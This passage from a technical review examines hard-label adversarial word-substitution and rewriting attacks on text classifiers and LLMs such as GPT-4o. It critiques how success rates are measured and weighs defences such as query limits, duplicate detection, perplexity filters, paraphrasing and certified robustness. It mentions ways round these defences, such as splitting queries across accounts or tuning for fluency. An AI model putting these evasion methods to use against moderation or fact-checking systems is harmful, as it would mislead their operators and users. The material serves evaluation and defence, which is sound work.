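| 7 | 0.27% | 14 | 3.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 11 | 1.0% |

If each text is queried only once, testing 100 texts that don't fool the classifier is practically certain to produce at least one false success. Querying each text five times makes a single label more than 99% reliable, but a budget of 100 queries then covers only 20 texts. Testing all 100 texts with less than a 5% chance of a false success takes 11 queries per text, or 1,100 in total.

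Repeating a query only when the first answer is wrong takes far fewer queries than repeating every one. About ten of the 100 useless texts get a wrong label the first time, and seven fresh queries for each bring the total to about 170. At that rate, 100 queries cover about 59 texts. The chance of even one false success among the 100 useless texts is 2.7%. The first answer must not count towards the majority, since it is the reason the tester repeated the query. This method misses one in ten of the texts whose usual label is wrong.

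Label noise affects some attacks more than others. HLBB uses a single label to decide whether to restore a word, so one wrong label can misdirect the rest of the search. SGFL-Attack never submits the same text twice, so it can't detect a success caused by noise. PivotAttack averages over many masked copies. With two labels and 10% noise, a true retention precision of p appears as 0.1 + 0.8p, which shrinks the differences between words by a fifth but leaves their expected order unchanged.

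A reliability of 90% may be optimistic for the texts that matter most. Attacks that restore original words stop close to the decision boundary, where a model's answers are likely to be least stable. If the usual label appears on only 60% of queries, a majority vote needs about 65 repeats to return that label 95% of the time. For such a text, the share of wrong labels is more informative than the majority label. The original text needs repeated queries too, because the model may already mislabel it much of the time without an attack.

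Repeating a query is useless if the service returns a stored answer. A provider may also update the model during the test, and Bethany and colleagues warn that such updates could make their results hard to reproduce. Resubmitting some of the original texts at the end is a simple check for updates.

### Refusals and answers outside the list

Liang and colleagues asked their language models to answer with a single digit, and excluded texts that a model refused to classify. They don't say how many texts they excluded. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 texts and the attack succeeds on 300 of the other 900. The success rate is 33% if the tester excludes refusals, 30% if the tester counts them as failures and 40% if the tester counts them as successes.

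Whether a classifier's refusal to give a label counts as a successful attack depends on what the deployed system does next. An attack on a moderation system succeeds if the system publishes comments the classifier refuses to label, but not if it holds them for a person to read. Likewise, counting ClaimBuster's "not enough info" answers as errors, as Bethany and colleagues did, makes sense only if the user needs a verdict.

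A model may also return a label that isn't one of the options. For example, it might return "happy" when the options are sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise. The tester should decide before the test whether to count that as joy, an error or no answer. Otherwise a different word for the same emotion can look like a successful attack.

### Results against language models

The next table gives PivotAttack's results against the small Qwen2.5 model, with 100 queries per text. "Zero-shot" means that the model received instructions but no training for the task. As explained earlier, Liang and colleagues seem to count a text as a success even if the model mislabelled it before the attack. The corrected columns exclude these texts. If a is the original accuracy and s is the reported success rate, the corrected rate is (s − (1 − a)) / a.

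| Dataset | Zero-shot: accuracy, reported success | Zero-shot: corrected | Fine-tuned: accuracy, reported success | Fine-tuned: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 79.7%, 44.1% | 29.9% | 97.0%, 32.1% | 30.0% |
| SST-2 | 85.3%, 52.6% | 44.4% | 95.8%, 29.6% | 26.5% |
| Yelp | 89.0%, 16.1% | 5.7% | 98.3%, 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Yahoo | 23.7%, 93.5% | 72.6% | 64.0%, 46.2% | 15.9% |

On MR, the attack overturns the same share of the model's correct answers with or without fine-tuning. The uncorrected success rate falls from 44.1% to 32.1% because the fine-tuned model makes fewer mistakes on ordinary reviews. On the other datasets, fine-tuning appears to make the model less vulnerable even after the correction. On Yahoo, the model without fine-tuning was too inaccurate for the 93.5% success rate against it to mean much.

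Guo and colleagues used their smallest query budgets to test larger chat models. The success rates come from the random initialisation that all their hard-label attacks share, and the figures for words changed are for LBA.

| Victim model | MR, 50 queries: success, words changed | Yelp, 200 queries: success, words changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7%, 14.0% | 97.1%, 8.2% |
| LLaMA 2 | 89.6%, 14.9% | 63.1%, 12.9% |
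| Vicuna | 96.6%, 11.4% | 74.7%, 9.8% |
| "GPT-4o" | 71.7%, 19.8% | 50.7%, 22.3% |

The chat models were much more robust than BERT on the long Yelp reviews. Against the model listed as GPT-4o, the attack failed on about half of the reviews and changed about 34 words per review in the rest, so many of those texts may no longer have their original meaning.

The paper identifies the model as GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20. This may be a mistake, because "tts" normally stands for text-to-speech, and a speech model wouldn't be an obvious choice for returning written labels. Either way, the figures shouldn't be read as results for the full GPT-4o.

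### Attacks when the labels are not fixed

Wang, Liang and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-4.1 from 2025, which was itself well behind the leading models by October 2026. Their paper, *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), deals with victims that may invent labels or return several at once. The attack, TDOA, turns these changing outputs into a small fixed set:

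1. It submits 50 texts to the victim and records whatever labels come back.
2. It converts each text and its labels into vectors and sorts them into three clusters. In a test on emotions, "joy", "love" and "happy" might end up together.
3. It trains a local classifier to predict the cluster from the text.
4. For each text to be attacked, it finds the cluster furthest away in meaning. It then deletes each word in turn to see which deletion most raises the local classifier's probability for that cluster.
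5. It replaces the highest-ranked words with synonyms until the local classifier changes its answer or the similarity to the original falls to 0.94.

The attack then submits its best candidate or its best five. The results below are for Twitter messages classified into six emotions and for SST5, a set of film-review sentences classified into five grades from very negative to very positive.

| Dataset and victim | TDOA, one query | TDOA, five queries | LimeAttack, about 26 queries |
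|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, GPT-4o | 40.8% | 63.7% | 23.1% |
| Emotion, GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 75.2% | 24.9% |
| SST5, GPT-4o | 32.0% | 56.1% | 31.1% |
| SST5, GPT-4.1 | 50.8% | 80.7% | 30.5% |

These counts leave out the 50 queries for the local classifier. That makes little difference to someone attacking a thousand texts, but attacking a single text takes 51 queries.

The bigger problem is that any change of label counts as a success, including a move from "very negative" to "negative" or from "joy" to "happy". Random variation counts too. If a model departed from its usual label on 10% of queries, submitting the unaltered text five times would "succeed" 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Wang and colleagues report no baseline for unaltered text, and they check meaning only with an automatic similarity score.

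It is also unclear why the attack works. With 50 texts, batches of 32 and three passes through the data, the local classifier gets only six training steps. Success also stayed between 40% and 50% when Wang and colleagues replaced their text vectors with one-hot vectors, which carry no information about meaning. The clusters may therefore matter less than the synonym replacements, which could be tested by comparing the attack with random synonym replacement. The comparison with other attacks also contains an error: the figures for HQA-Attack and LeapAttack against GPT-4.1 are identical on both datasets, including the number of queries.

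For victim classifiers that return several labels, Wang and colleagues measure the average share of the original labels that the attack removes. If "joy, surprise, love" becomes "joy, anger", the attack has removed two of the three labels, for a score of 67%. The measure ignores labels that the attack adds, so a change from "joy" to "joy, anger" scores zero. With one query, TDOA scored between 29% and 53% against three emotion classifiers.

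### Limiting queries and spotting near-duplicates

An operator who finds that an attack works can easily add a query limit to make it harder to run. However, tests by Guo and colleagues showed that against attacks with no cap on changes, a limit mainly lowers the quality of the adversarial texts. The limit has to be very low to stop SEP-Attack, which submits ten texts, or TDOA, which submits one to five. An attacker with several accounts can also divide the queries between them.

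Checking for near-duplicates detects an attack by the similarity of its queries instead of their number. If two altered versions of a 20-word review each differ from the original in three words, they share at least 14 words in the same positions. Two successive proposals in LBA's search can differ in a single word. Few ordinary users submit dozens of such versions, though some edit and resubmit a rejected comment once or twice.

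PivotAttack is even more conspicuous. Up to 80 of its 100 queries are copies of the text with part of it replaced by an unknown-word marker, which no ordinary review contains. The attacker could delete the words instead, but the copies would still overlap heavily.

TDOA would be hard to detect this way because the 50 texts used to train its local classifier are unrelated to each other. Whole-sentence rewrites are also hard to detect, since they may share few words with the original. The rewriting attack by Bethany and colleagues requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.61, so a detector with the same encoder and threshold would match every accepted rewrite to its original, but it would probably also match many different claims about the same subject.

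When a new text matches an earlier one, returning the earlier text's label would deprive the attacker of information, but it would also give "I highly doubt it" the label of "I highly recommend it". Slowing the account's queries or sending the text to a human reviewer is safer. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues report tests against a duplicate detector, so it is unclear how many queries their attacks could make before being caught.

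### Filters for grammar and perplexity

A filter can reject texts that contain many errors or have high perplexity, but ordinary writing often has both. IMDB reviews typically contain about ten errors that LanguageTool detects, and LBA adds about one more, which is not enough to stand out.

Even a fairly good filter produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 texts are adversarial, and a filter catches 60% of them while flagging 5% of ordinary texts. It flags six adversarial texts and about 500 ordinary ones. Those wrongly flagged are likely to include people who use slang or dialect, or write in a second language. An operator can reduce the harm by using the filter only to choose texts for a second check.

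Perplexity filters work best against attacks that can make few queries. Against WordLSTM on IMDB, the average perplexity of HQA-Attack's texts fell from 137 with 400 queries to 75 with 1,000, so limiting queries would make this attack easier to detect. The limit would do little against LBA, whose texts already averaged 75 with 400 queries. An attacker who knows about the filter can also give fluency more weight in LBA's search.

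Language-model rewrites that fooled the fact-checking pipelines had lower perplexity than the original claims, so a filter that rejects high-perplexity text would be more likely to block the original claims than the rewrites.

### Simplifying the text before classifying it

An operator can rewrite every text before it reaches the classifier, instead of rejecting suspicious ones. Bethany and colleagues noticed that successful adversarial rewrites of claims were longer and harder to read than the originals, and used hedging words such as "reportedly" and "potentially". As a defence, they had GPT-4o simplify each adversarial rewrite and remove unnecessary qualifiers while keeping its meaning.

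| Pipeline | Success without simplification | Success with simplification | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30.4% | 10.6% | 65% |
| Verifact | 40.3% | 20.8% | 49% |
| Sonar | 20.0% | 10.4% | 48% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.0% | 58.3% | 40% |

These are large reductions, but Bethany and colleagues seem to have simplified rewrites that had already succeeded. A real attacker would query the defended pipeline and keep the rewrites that survived simplification. Some of the original successes may also have been due to chance. If so, the classifier would often return the correct verdict on a second submission even without simplification, so the test needs a control that resubmits the same rewrites unchanged.

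The study gives no accuracy for ordinary claims after simplification, which could decide whether the defence is worth using. Simplification may make a true claim false, for example by removing "reportedly". If one claim in 1,000 is an attack, a one-percentage-point fall in accuracy on ordinary claims adds about ten errors per 1,000 claims, while the defence prevents less than one. The defence could still be worthwhile if a successful attack does much more damage than an ordinary mistake.

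Wang and colleagues tried a similar defence against TDOA, using GPT-4o to paraphrase each text. The attack's success rate against GPT-4o on the emotion dataset fell from 40.8% to 21.4%, but against GPT-4.1 on SST5 it fell only from 50.8% to 44.3%. Adding a warning about adversarial text to the model's instructions was cheaper but less effective, lowering the success rate by 3.5 to 6.8 percentage points.

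### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training adds altered texts, with their original labels, to the training data. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues described earlier, it did not noticeably improve robustness.

Realistic adversarial examples are slow to produce and check, so an operator may want to harden a model with unrealistic ones instead. *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi et al., 2022) tests whether this protects against realistic attacks in text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. Depending on the application, unrealistic examples either worked as well as realistic ones or brought only a limited improvement. An operator therefore has to test whether the hardening protects their own system against realistic attacks.

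Training on poor examples can also make the classifier learn mistakes. Judging by the volunteers' answers on LBA's MR texts, up to about 300 of every 1,000 such examples could have a wrong label. Having people check the examples before training would prevent most of these errors and show how serious the original test result was.

After retraining, the tester needs to run the attack again from the start, not just resubmit the old adversarial texts, because the model may have learned those texts while remaining vulnerable to new ones. Also testing with at least one attack that contributed no training examples gives a better idea of how far the improvement extends.

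### Guarantees against word replacement

Testing can show only that particular attacks failed, whereas certified robustness is a proof that no combination of permitted replacements changes the label. Randomised smoothing, which Bethany and colleagues list among the main defences for text, is one way to get such a proof. The system makes many copies of a text, replaces each word in each copy with a random choice from its list of synonyms, classifies the copies, and returns the most common label.

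Suppose a share p of all possible copies gets the correct label. An attacker replaces R words, and each new word's synonym list shares a fraction q of its entries with the old word's list, which is equally long. The two sets of copies then overlap by q^R, so the share with the correct label can fall by at most 1 − q^R. The label is safe if

p − (1 − q^R) > 1/2.

With p = 0.95 and q = 0.8, the left side is 0.75 for one replacement, 0.59 for two and 0.46 for three, so the proof covers up to two replacements. In practice, the system has to estimate p from a sample. If 100 copies all get the correct label, the operator can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.97, but this takes 100 runs of the classifier per text.

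Another method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each part of the network could take under all permitted word replacements. It then trains the network to keep the correct label throughout that range. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues used it in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) to train a model that kept 75% accuracy on IMDB under adversarially chosen replacements, compared with 8% after normal training and 35% after training on randomly altered texts.

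Both kinds of proof cover only the replacements on the list, so they don't protect against an attacker who rewrites a phrase or uses a synonym missing from it. A longer list isn't necessarily better. If "doubt" is listed as a replacement for "recommend", a classifier that labels "I highly recommend it" as positive must also label "I highly doubt it" as positive to meet the guarantee.
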